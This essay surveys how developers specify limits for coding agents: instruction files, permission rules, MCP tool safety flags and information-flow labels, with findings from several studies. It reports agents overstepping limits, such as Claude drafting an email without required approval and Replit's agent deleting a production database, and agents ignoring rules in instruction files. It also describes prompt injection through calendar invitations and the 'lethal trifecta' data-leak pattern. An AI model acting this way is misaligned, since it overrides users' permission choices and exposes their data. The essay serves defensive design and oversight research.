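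Experts in formal methods may be too ready to blame other people's training. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analysed interviews with 29 practitioners about methods that prove code correct, and they were franker about the cost. Ten raised the balance of costs and benefits as an obstacle, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Nineteen mentioned the expertise it takes, and twelve mentioned the difficulty of maintaining proofs as code changes. Most (22) considered how critical the software is when deciding whether verification is useful. The interviewees were also unusually sympathetic to formal methods, since more than half of those interviewed had helped to develop the tools they used.

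Even developers who agree to write specifications may disagree about what one is. *Not All Specifications Are Created Equal* (2024) reports on introducing formal verification to experienced developers of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Some developers thought of a specification as a promise to the end user, some as an extension of the type system, and some as a description of the states a system can be in. For the `withdraw` routine, the first group might have written that customers can't withdraw more than they have, the second that an amount is never negative, and the third that a closed account never reopens.

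All of these are reasonable conditions, and a prover could confirm each one while the routine still deducted the amount twice. The smart-contract report warns that specifications can increase in number without adding much assurance. It recommends writing as many specifications as possible that record requirements, but writing specifications to help the prover only when the prover needs them. The number of rules would therefore be a poor measure of how well a company has specified an agent.

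### What AI has changed

Until recently, proof took a lot of work even with good tools. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* cites Microsoft's IronFleet project, which used an advanced automatic prover and still took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of verified code, or about four lines a day.

AI has reduced that labour sharply. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. A proof checker tests every step, so nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning. Agents that can write such proofs should also be able to repair a proof when the code changes, which would remove one of the main complaints of Brugger's interviewees.

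But the agents did not have to decide what to prove, because mathematicians had agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries. Companies seldom have an agreed statement of what their software should do. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* points out that many successes with verified code had an obvious goal. For instance, the C compiler CompCert must never translate a program wrongly. Eleven of the 29 interviewees in the study by Brugger and colleagues thought verification feasible only with well-defined requirements, and one called writing down the user's intent "the bottleneck".

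A proof checker can't detect that a theorem is the wrong one. An AI system could write a sorting function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] and still prove that it meets the first four conditions. If the system also chose the conditions, it might omit the fifth, and the proof would still be valid. A person therefore has to read the specification, and one interviewee found specifications harder to understand than code. Isabelle can check all 165,000 lines of the seL4 proof, but a person has to read 4,900 lines of specification to know exactly what the proof guarantees.

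AI can make specifications easier to write and test. Brooker and Desai expected AI assistants to soon help developers create formal models, and eight of Brugger's interviewees hoped for help with specifications and proofs. When proofs take little effort, developers can also test a specification by checking what follows from it. For example, a developer could ask an agent to prove, from the contract for `withdraw` alone, that a withdrawal never changes the account's owner. The attempt would fail and reveal the missing frame condition.

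Neither of these 2025 accounts measures how much time AI saves on specifications, and both appeared before the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI has probably reduced the work of deciding what to require much less than the work of proving that a system meets the requirements. An AI system can notice that the ban on sending out customer data also covers a customer's own order number and draft an exception in seconds. The company still has to decide whether it wants the exception, and for which data.

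## Instruction files and permission rules that developers write for agents

Developers already write down many decisions for coding agents voluntarily. They put some in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which the agent reads when a session starts. They put others in permission rules, which make the agent's platform allow, block or ask about actions that match a pattern. An instruction file can hold any English sentence, so its contents show what developers want from an agent when they don't have to learn a notation. A permission rule can express much less, but the platform enforces it.

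### What instruction files contain

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public code repositories for *Agent READMEs*. The shortest example they describe has 21 lines, and the longest has 329 lines in 74 sections. In their analysis of the contents, 75.9 per cent of files covered testing, 70.8 per cent implementation details and 68.1 per cent the program's architecture, but only 14.8 per cent covered security.

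The decision rule *b* + *r* > *c* helps explain the difference. A developer who leaves out a test command loses time the same day, whereas much of the benefit of a security rule goes to other people.

Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found more security guidance in a newer set of 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories. Averaged over four file formats, 29.9 per cent of files had a section on security or secrets. Part of the increase probably comes from a difference in method, because the share of files with performance requirements also more than doubled, from 14.5 to 33.6 per cent, and developers had no obvious reason to take up both subjects at once. The most common sections were lists of dos and don'ts, found in 81.2 per cent of files, so developers are willing to write prohibitions.

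Many projects keep separate instruction files for different agents, and these can disagree. The maintainers of Dawarich, a location-history app, use AGENTS.md to tell agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, but their CLAUDE.md requires Biome instead. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections and found different guidance in 16.1 per cent. Conflicting formatting rules do little damage, but if a ban on deleting production data appeared in only one file, agents that read a different file would not see it.

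### Security rules and built-in controls

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined how many of the security rules in instruction files a platform could enforce with its existing controls. Yan compared the rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files from August 2026 with Claude Code's permission rules, permission modes and sandbox settings. Yan excluded hooks because developers have to write code or rely on another model's judgment to use them.

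1. A program split each file into lines and sentences and kept those containing words such as "never", "must", "only" or "ask before". This produced 4,661 candidates.
2. A language model judged whether ignoring each candidate could cause a security or privacy harm and, if so, whether a built-in control could apply the rule. It counted 870 security rules and found a control for 144 of them, or 16.6 per cent.
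3. Two security practitioners independently judged the same 180 candidates without seeing the model's answers. The sample had 60 candidates that the model considered unrelated to security, 60 security rules without a control and 60 with one.
4. Yan settled their 22 disagreements by reference to a fixed list of Claude Code's controls.

The two practitioners agreed about the control for 111 of the 115 candidates that both considered security rules. The result depends much more on what counts as a match. Under a loose standard, a control only has to be able to target the command, file or domain in the rule. One practitioner's labels gave a match rate of 14.3 per cent, close to the model's 16.6 per cent. The strict standard requires a control to cover the whole rule, including its conditions and who has to approve the action, without also blocking many safe actions. Only 4.4 per cent of the rules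 met it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7).

Two corrections turn 16.6 per cent into 4.4. Only 35 per cent of the model's 144 matches met the strict standard, which leaves about 50. The model had also missed about a third of the real security rules, while 10.6 per cent of those it counted were not security rules at all. The corrected total is therefore

870 × 0.894 ÷ 0.672 ≈ 1,160,

and 50 is about 4.4 per cent of 1,160.

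"Do not run rails credentials" is a rule that passes, because a permission rule can block exactly that command. Yan found four reasons why others fail:

| Why no control matches | Rule | What the nearest control can do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule has a condition | "run npm publish only when cutting a release" | Block the command or ask about it, but every time |
| The rule concerns content | "never commit secrets" | Match a command or a file's location, but not read what the file contains |
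| The rule depends on meaning or on the state of a system | "the backend reads but never writes portfolio.locked_amount" | Restrict access to whole files, but not to one item of the program's data |
| The rule concerns where data goes | "only LLM API calls leave the network" | Permit or block internet domains, but not kinds of request |

The instruction "Do not send customer data outside the company" fails for at least two of these reasons, since it concerns both what a message contains and where it goes.

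The strict standard is arguably too demanding for rules with conditions. For example, `npm publish` releases a package to the public, which most projects do rarely, so a developer might be happy with a prompt every time. The 4.4 per cent figure counts only the rules that a control can reproduce exactly, and controls could provide some useful protection for others.

Developers get no indication of which rules a control enforces. A compiler reports mistakes in code, but CLAUDE.md gives no warning when a rule will have no effect, so Yan calls it a "write-only channel". The wording doesn't help either, because some rules with "never" and "must" are enforced and others aren't. Yan suggests that platforms show beside each rule whether a control enforces it.

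The study has several limits. A practitioner read 50 of the files in full and found 95 security rules, but the extraction program had found only 63 of them, or 66.3 per cent. It missed rules that developers had phrased as plain statements, and nobody knows how often those rules have a control. The results cover one product at one date, and 58 per cent of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. Teams may also enforce a rule with hooks or automatic tests that the file doesn't mention.

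The language model also sorted the unmatched rules by what it would take to enforce them. It classified 446 of the 870 security rules, just over half, as enforceable by a fixed check if somebody wrote the code. Nobody validated this sorting, but if it is roughly right, the main obstacle is turning written rules into code, which several tools now try to automate.

### Whether agents follow the prose

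A rule that no control enforces can still work if the model obeys it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested an instruction that is easy to follow and check: begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, agents never wrote the comment unless an instruction file told them to. With the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 60 to 68 per cent of functions, depending on the file's length.

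Most of what developers might adjust made no detectable difference to compliance. McMillan lengthened the file from 25 lines to 500, moved the instruction within it, spread the guidance over several files and added a contradictory instruction. The task mattered more, with compliance at 71 per cent when the agent built a new dashboard and 45 per cent when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by about 5.6 per cent for each additional function.

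Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82 per cent in the same study, although in a later version of Claude Code with different settings, and more capable models have appeared since. An agent may also take a ban on leaking data more seriously than a comment. But a developer who needs that ban to hold every time can't rely on a rate like 82 per cent.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) looked at real projects instead. It checked whether 6,541 code changes by agents complied with the instruction files in 268 repositories, using a model to generate a test for each instruction that left visible evidence in the code. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never.

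Agents seem especially likely to ignore rules that tell them not to proceed. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on work in open-source projects that restrict contributions by AI. Agents sometimes followed rules that added a step to the work. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, for example, disclosed that an AI had written the code in 37 per cent of runs and carried out the required verification in 42 per cent. But no agent ever refused the work or handed it to a person when a rule required it.

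Part of the explanation is that agents opened the file containing the policy in only 12 of 347 runs. But even when the researchers quoted the ban word for word, three of the four agents never refused, and the fourth refused in at most 10 per cent of runs. The test was hard because obeying the ban meant abandoning the task. Agents may more readily obey a ban on one dangerous command, since it usually leaves them another way to finish.

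Checks outside the model improve compliance with instruction files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test of ContextCov, a tool that compiles these files into such checks. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with the checks and 67.0 per cent when the same rules were only in the prompt. The article also cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which agents followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90 per cent of their choices. So developers have to keep instruction files accurate even though they can't depend on agents to follow them.

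A written specification can also influence a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents, which built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Teams made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's.

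In one variant, the manager first wrote a safety specification for the whole system and gave it to every coder. Across five models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points. Putting one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, raised it by 26 points, and doing both raised it by 32. The specification alone helped some models more than others. It barely changed how often agents tested the finished program or noticed missed cases, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious in its own part of the work.

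### What platforms let people specify

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. They counted which ways of limiting an agent each one offered:

| Mechanism | What the user does | Systems | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Chooses the folders, services or networks that the agent can reach | 16 | Users widen the limits and seldom narrow them again |
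| Runtime approval | Approves or refuses single actions | 15 | Frequent prompts wear users out |
| Policy rules | Writes down what the agent may do | 14 | Formal rules are hard to write, and the model itself interprets English ones |
| Trust labels | Marks how far to trust a source of data | 0 | Users have to reason about where data came from |

The count for policy rules includes instruction files, so fewer than 14 systems may enforce the rules that users write. Scope settings that are too broad can lead to serious failures. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang, Li and Tian attribute to a sandbox that gave the agent access to live systems during development work.

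The popularity of scope settings, approvals and policies doesn't by itself show that human decisions are more reliable than automatic ones, although some regard it as evidence of this. Approval prompts may also be popular because they are much easier to build than labels that follow data through a model.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers, with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposals aimed for little work for the user, formally precise rules and predictable enforcement, but none achieved all three. Of the 12 that reduced the user's work, five also had predictable enforcement and another two had formal rules.

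The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to let another model decide, with little explanation. In the Claude app, users could set a tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The test dates from early summer and the product may have changed since, but it shows that a platform may not apply even a three-way setting as the user expects.

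### Rules that postpone the decision

A simple menu of rules would avoid most of the annotation burden, but people may not use it to make decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

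One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
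|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

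The 35 rule-writers set 140 rules: 114 "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision, but that alone doesn't explain the weak protection, because people in the other groups also had to decide about all seven excessive actions. The rule-writers approved these actions more often when asked. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected, or a prompt produced by their own rule looked routine, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Participants who chose "never" dropped out of the comparison, which may have left a more permissive group, though few chose it except for private information.

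"Ask" was a reasonable choice for three of the four kinds of action. Choosing "never" for spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride that the agent was supposed to book. But both actions involving private information were overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that kind. If everyone had chosen "never" for private information and made every other decision as before, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40 to 54 per cent, with no loss of necessary actions. Participants couldn't have known this when they set their rules.

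The setting was artificial, with no real money or messages and an average session of about 11 minutes. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

Yan built a classifier to tell a platform which tools send or delete things. The classifier is a language model that assigns the categories based on a tool's name, description and expected inputs. On 100 unseen tools, it matched human labellers on the main action for 90 per cent and on the full set of actions for 69 per cent. In a simulation where the user had chosen "never" for a category, it failed to block 14 per cent of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent.

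These tools were deliberately difficult, but their descriptions were honest. An attacker could write a misleading description. The classifier was also inconsistent, giving five of ten hard tools different action labels across repeated runs. Yan concludes that the classifier can support a permission system but is not reliable enough to be a security boundary. Flags set by a tool's author could supply the same information, but they have their own problems.

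### What software practitioners rule out

Yan excluded people who work in the software industry, so developers might behave differently. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 61.7 per cent said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9 per cent email or other personal information, and 56.1 per cent root access, which gives full control of a machine. Only 23.4 per cent ruled out deletion, but 69.2 per cent were less likely to permit it than other actions.

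Of those asked, 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant an agent read-only access. This makes sense for someone worried about damage to files, but reading a customer's record is also the first step in leaking it. The danger depends on what other tools the agent has, and a prompt about a single action doesn't show those tools.

Of the respondents, 50.5 per cent said they set limits before the agent starts, and 69.2 per cent said they step in while it works. One interviewee described setting limits by listing directories the agent can't touch and commands it can't use. These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues did not inspect anyone's settings.

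Relying on prompts leads to approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they approve them without properly considering them. A single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, according to Wang, Li and Tian. In the practitioner survey, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

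Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. That doesn't prove users are fatigued, since most requests may be harmless. In Yan's experiment, people who had to review every action approved 94 per cent of the necessary ones but only 40 per cent of the excessive ones, so they were paying attention. But they saw only 18 prompts, and a developer may see that many in a morning.

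### Which intentions people settle in advance

People readily write down how to do the work, such as which command runs the tests, and ban things they can name and would almost never want, such as a particular command, a folder or root access. Many software practitioners would also put passwords and personal data off limits, but the platforms' controls often can't recognise these in a file or a message.

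Developers avoid deciding in advance about actions that are only sometimes right, especially spending, sending and deleting. In instruction files, they attach a condition ("only when cutting a release") that no built-in control can check. When given a menu of fixed choices, people pick "ask". Both approaches are sensible ways to avoid a rule that would often be wrong, but they leave the decision to a model or, with "ask", to a tired person.

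Narrower questions would probably get more definite answers. "May this agent email people outside the company?" is easier to settle than a question about sending in general. Yan proposes that platforms find these narrower rules by watching what users approve. If a user approves several messages to the same colleague, for example, the platform could suggest allowing that recipient and keep asking about others. This is risky because, as the practitioner survey shows, users may approve some messages because they are tired or facing a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn platforms not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Users would need to approve a suggested rule deliberately, when they aren't busy with something else.

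## Optional safety flags on agent tools

A rule such as "ask before deleting anything" works only if the platform can identify which tools delete things. Yan's classifier had to predict this, but a tool's author usually knows it. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let authors declare it with four optional true-or-false flags.

### Four flags and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol maintainers link each flag to a decision that an agent's platform can make:

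| Flag | Question it answers | Default | What a platform can do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes do more than add something? | Yes | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with an open-ended set of outside parties? | Yes | Treat its output as possibly untrusted |

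All four flags default to the cautious value, so a platform should assume that a tool with no flags can change and destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems.

The maintainers advise authors to set a flag where the default is too pessimistic. On a server for a private calendar, three tools would have these values:

| Flag | `list_events` | `add_event` | `delete_event` |
|---|---|---|---|
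| Read-only | Yes | No (default) | No (default) |
| Destructive | Irrelevant | No | Yes (default) |
| Idempotent | Irrelevant | No (default) | Yes |
| Open-world | No | No | No |

The author has to write only six values, two for each tool. For `list_events`, they look like this:

```
"annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
```

The idempotent flag matters when a connection fails before the platform receives a reply. Repeating `delete_event` does no harm, but repeating `add_event` may create a second event. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made the flag more useful by removing a way to resume interrupted replies, so platforms now have to send the call again as a new request.

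All four defaults are correct for a tool that runs any command it receives, so its author can leave every flag out. A reader then can't tell whether the author considered the flags or didn't know about them.

### Coverage in a random sample

Developers leave most tools without flags. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 in the official registry that come from npm, a directory of JavaScript packages, and run on the user's own machine. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying a password. Of the 400, 195 ran, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and 2 were unavailable. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8 per cent) had no flags.

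All but one of the 195 servers supported a version of the protocol that includes the flags, so outdated software doesn't explain the gap. The defaults may be right for some of the unflagged tools, but they are unlikely to be right for every tool on most servers.

Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 flagged every tool and 122 flagged none. Python programmers, by contrast, annotate some parts of a program and leave others unannotated. The pattern suggests that developers make one decision for the whole server, and that the work of flagging each tool isn't what deters those who flag none. They may not know about the flags or may see no reason to use them. A software library or coding agent that adds flags to every tool would also produce this pattern.

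"Flagged" here means that a tool has at least one flag. Afsar doesn't report coverage for each flag, so the share of tools with an open-world flag, for example, could be anywhere up to 41.2 per cent.

The estimate is also less precise than a sample of 2,766 tools would suggest, because those tools reflect only 194 independent decisions. The share of servers with flags is 37 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 30 to 44). One server supplied 300 tools, or 11 per cent of the total, and could noticeably shift the figure for tools. The sample also excludes remote servers, which made up about half of the registry in August 2026.

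A sample of well-known servers would have given a better result. In an earlier set of 24 reference and popular servers, 16 of which ran, Afsar found that 41.5 per cent of tools had no flags.

### Why schemas are in better shape

Afsar found no fatal errors in the tools' input schemas, which describe the arguments each tool accepts. This is probably because a platform needs the schema to call the tool. Developers notice a broken schema because their tool fails, whereas a missing safety flag doesn't cause a failure. This is an inference, since Afsar didn't interview developers, and libraries that generate schemas from code could also explain the result.

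Tool descriptions fit the same explanation. Of the 2,766 tools, 2,759 had one. Models use descriptions to choose tools, so tool authors benefit from writing good ones. In an experiment in *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models chose between servers that did the same job. They chose a server 72 per cent of the time if its descriptions met the researchers' quality standard, compared with a baseline of 20 per cent. Flags brought authors little visible benefit. According to the MCP maintainers, as of March 2026 no platform let users filter tools by flag or showed the flags in approval prompts.

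However, developers sometimes get even necessary information wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that 3,449 of 10,831 servers described at least one parameter incorrectly. A program can easily check that an argument has a type and a description, but not that the description is right.

Another MCP flag shows the danger of a permissive default. A server can mark a tool's result as an error, and the platform otherwise assumes that the call succeeded. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes tests in which 5,983 results had no error mark. A language model judged that 3,536 of them (59 per cent) were errors, which the servers had reported only in ordinary text. The safety flags have cautious defaults, which prevent a platform from assuming that an unmarked tool is safe, but only if the platform applies them.

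### What an untrusted flag is worth

A server's author can set any flag to any value, so the protocol requires platforms to distrust flags unless they trust the server. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, questioned how a platform could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that platforms should ignore all of an untrusted server's annotations, even a tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling all the flags hints and letting each platform decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, which documents one of the official programming libraries, is closer to Hosmer's view. It tells platforms never to base decisions about using tools on flags from untrusted servers.

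The cautious defaults strengthen Spahr-Summers's objection. Because platforms already treat unflagged tools as dangerous, only flags that mark a tool as safe change their behaviour, and those are the flags a malicious author has a reason to falsify. A flag that marks a tool as dangerous is more believable, since an author gains little by setting it falsely, but it helps only on platforms that don't apply the defaults.

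Flags are most useful when the platform has another reason to trust a server's author, for instance because a company runs its own servers. The maintainers report that most platforms don't make such distinctions and trust any server the user chooses to install.

Trustworthy flags can also help against attackers who control a document but not the server. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions on a web page and email private records to the attacker. The web and email tools may come from honest developers, whose flags could help a platform notice the combination before any data leaves.

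### Descriptions that don't match the code

Honest authors also make mistakes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for tools on 2,214 Python servers. A program collected the code that each tool could run and gave it to a language model with the description. It asked the model once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the answers contradicted each other, it asked the model to resolve the contradiction.

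The program found mismatches between description and code in 1,907 tools, which is 9.9 per cent of all 19,200 tools, or 11.2 per cent of the 17,030 it could compare. One tool, for example, offered weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Thirty-five per cent of servers had at least one mismatched tool, but 183 servers accounted for 60 per cent of the cases.

Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the program's judgments by hand. Of 200 reported mismatches, 8 were false alarms, and of 200 tools that passed, 5 had a mismatch the program missed. Applying those error rates to the whole set raises the estimate from 11.2 to about 13 per cent, although five missed cases are too few for a precise correction.

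The most common fault, found in 35.4 per cent of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. This wastes an agent's time but usually wouldn't make a safety flag false. Undeclared side effects are more serious and made up 24.8 per cent of cases, or about 470 tools. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves the city a user asks about and sends the query to an analytics service. A developer who overlooked those effects when writing the description would probably also mark the tool as read-only.

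These figures don't measure how often flags are wrong. A flag has only two values, so it leaves less room for error than a paragraph of English. But an author may set it without much thought, and a wrong value doesn't cause a visible failure.

### Directories that require flags

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory of servers for their products, and both require flags. Anthropic's policy requires "all applicable annotations" and names the read-only and destructive flags and the title. Anthropic reports that missing flags are the most common problem with submissions and cause 30 per cent of rejections. OpenAI requires three flags, leaving only the idempotent one optional. A developer's forum post, *MCP submission blocked*, quotes an error from OpenAI's form, which blocks submission until every tool has all three set to true or false. This removes the ambiguity of a missing flag, because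 authors must set even the cautious value explicitly.

Neither company publishes the share of listed tools that have flags. If the companies apply their rules, it should be close to 100 per cent for newly accepted servers, compared with 41 per cent in Afsar's sample. The rejections suggest that many developers add flags only when someone insists. For instance, the developer of the task manager AiDD added flags to all 11 of its tools after Anthropic's reviewers asked for them, according to AiDD's *Response to Anthropic MCP Review Team Feedback*. Flags added for one directory are part of the server, so other platforms can read them too.

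Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time but always asks before running destructive ones, so developers may be tempted to flag a tool as read-only when it isn't. Anthropic helps keep the flags meaningful by rejecting any tool that can either read or change data depending on its arguments, such as a general `api_request` tool, and telling the developer to split it. Microsoft similarly removed functions such as `strcpy` that its buffer annotations couldn't describe. But checks on the flags' accuracy are uneven, because Anthropic scans every submission automatically while its reviewers test each tool only on servers that it selects for "Verified" status.

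OpenAI asks developers to justify each flag in writing, and its *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists a mismatch between flags and behaviour as a common reason for rejection. After publication, OpenAI periodically fetches the tools' descriptions, schemas and flags and checks any changes. It doesn't keep a copy of the server's code, and tool calls go to the live server. A developer could therefore add an upload to a read-only tool without changing its flags, and the periodic check wouldn't detect it.

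### One flag with several definitions

The protocol contrasts destructive changes with ones that only add something. Anthropic applies the destructive flag to tools that modify or delete data, while OpenAI applies it to tools with irreversible outcomes, including sent messages. A tool that marks a task as done is destructive by Anthropic's definition but not by OpenAI's, because the user can unmark the task. Read literally, only OpenAI's definition makes `send_email` destructive, since sending a message can't be undone but doesn't modify or delete existing data. A server normally gives every platform the same value, so its author may be unable to satisfy both companies' definitions.

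OpenAI's definition of read-only excludes even tools that write a log, so Shi and colleagues' weather tool wouldn't qualify. Its definition of open-world has a more dangerous gap, because a tool limited to a private account counts as closed even if another company hosts the account. `list_events` therefore counts as closed, but outsiders can often add text to a private calendar by sending an invitation. The MCP maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar event's description and used them to attack an agent that could also run code. A platform that inspected only the output of open-world tools would have missed those instructions.

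The open-world flag also combines two different dangers. A web search brings in untrusted content and an email tool can send private data out, but both get the same value. To enforce "do not send customer data outside the company", a platform must identify which tools can send data and which read customer data. None of the four flags identifies the tools that read customer data.

### Proposals for more flags

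In March 2026 the maintainers listed five open proposals for new flags or closely related features. The one most relevant to data leaks would add trust and sensitivity annotations. People at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after finding gaps when they used MCP in their own products. Another would add a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces, and the other three would each add a single flag: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

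The maintainers also suggested five questions for judging such proposals. A reader of Willison's newsletter had proposed a flag for tools that read private data, which shows how the questions work:

| Question | Answer for a "reads private data" flag |
|---|---|
| What would a platform do differently? | Block or question outgoing messages after the tool has run |
| Does the flag need trust to be useful? | "Yes" is useful from anyone, but "no" only from a trusted author |
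| Could a custom field do the job? | Within one company, but other platforms would ignore the field |
| Does it help with combinations of tools? | Yes, because the danger arises when the agent can also send data out |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint, if something else, such as a network control, provides any guarantee |

The first question helps catch flags that sound sensible but have no effect. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, raised it about an early draft of the governance proposal because it wasn't clear how a platform would act on the new annotations. The third question gives companies a way to try out a flag before proposing it, since MCP already lets them attach custom fields to tools.

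Demand for more flags depends on how people use agents. According to the maintainers, developers who rely on sandboxes barely notice the existing flags, while large companies want many more, partly as input for software that enforces company policy. Such software might block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. Developers can combine a sandbox with this kind of rule, but the sandbox can't replace the rule when the agent needs to use email, because blocking the mail server would stop harmless messages too.

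A group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies has been discussing the proposals since spring 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the group can make recommendations but not change the standard. Its agenda includes whether to allow flags on a tool's results as well as on the tool itself. A flag on `search_emails` has to cover every possible search, whereas a flag on a result could distinguish a newsletter from a customer's complaint.

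None of the proposed flags has been adopted. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol left the original four unchanged, and in late November the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals included no new flags. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, and the maintainers will include only proposals that are final by mid-January. A new flag that misses that deadline will have to wait until at least September 2027.

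## Trust and confidentiality labels on the data an agent reads

A label on each piece of data can be more precise than a flag on the tool that returned it. It also stays useful after the tool has finished, because the platform can track what the agent has read. This method, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s, and Microsoft has been adapting it to agents.

### Label, combine, check

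Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps:

1. Label every piece of data that the agent reads. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. The confidentiality label can be a single word, such as "private", or a list of permitted readers.
2. Combine the labels when data mixes. A summary of two documents is trusted only if both documents are, and only people who may read both may read the summary.
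3. Check the labels before each tool call, then allow the call, block it or ask a person.

Reader lists combine by intersection, so if *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the permitted readers of two documents, only readers in *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ may read anything based on both.

Suppose Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply without approval.

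The rule is cautious, so a reply to Priya now needs approval too, even if it contains nothing from Marco's email. The platform can't rule out that the reply contains something from that email, because a language model processes everything it has read together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and elsewhere, treats separating the sources inside a model as an open research problem.

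The ban on sending out customer data needs an exception for sending customers their own data, which reader lists can also provide. If an order's permitted readers are the company's staff and the customer who placed it, the check lets the agent email the order number to that customer but blocks the same email to anyone else outside the company.

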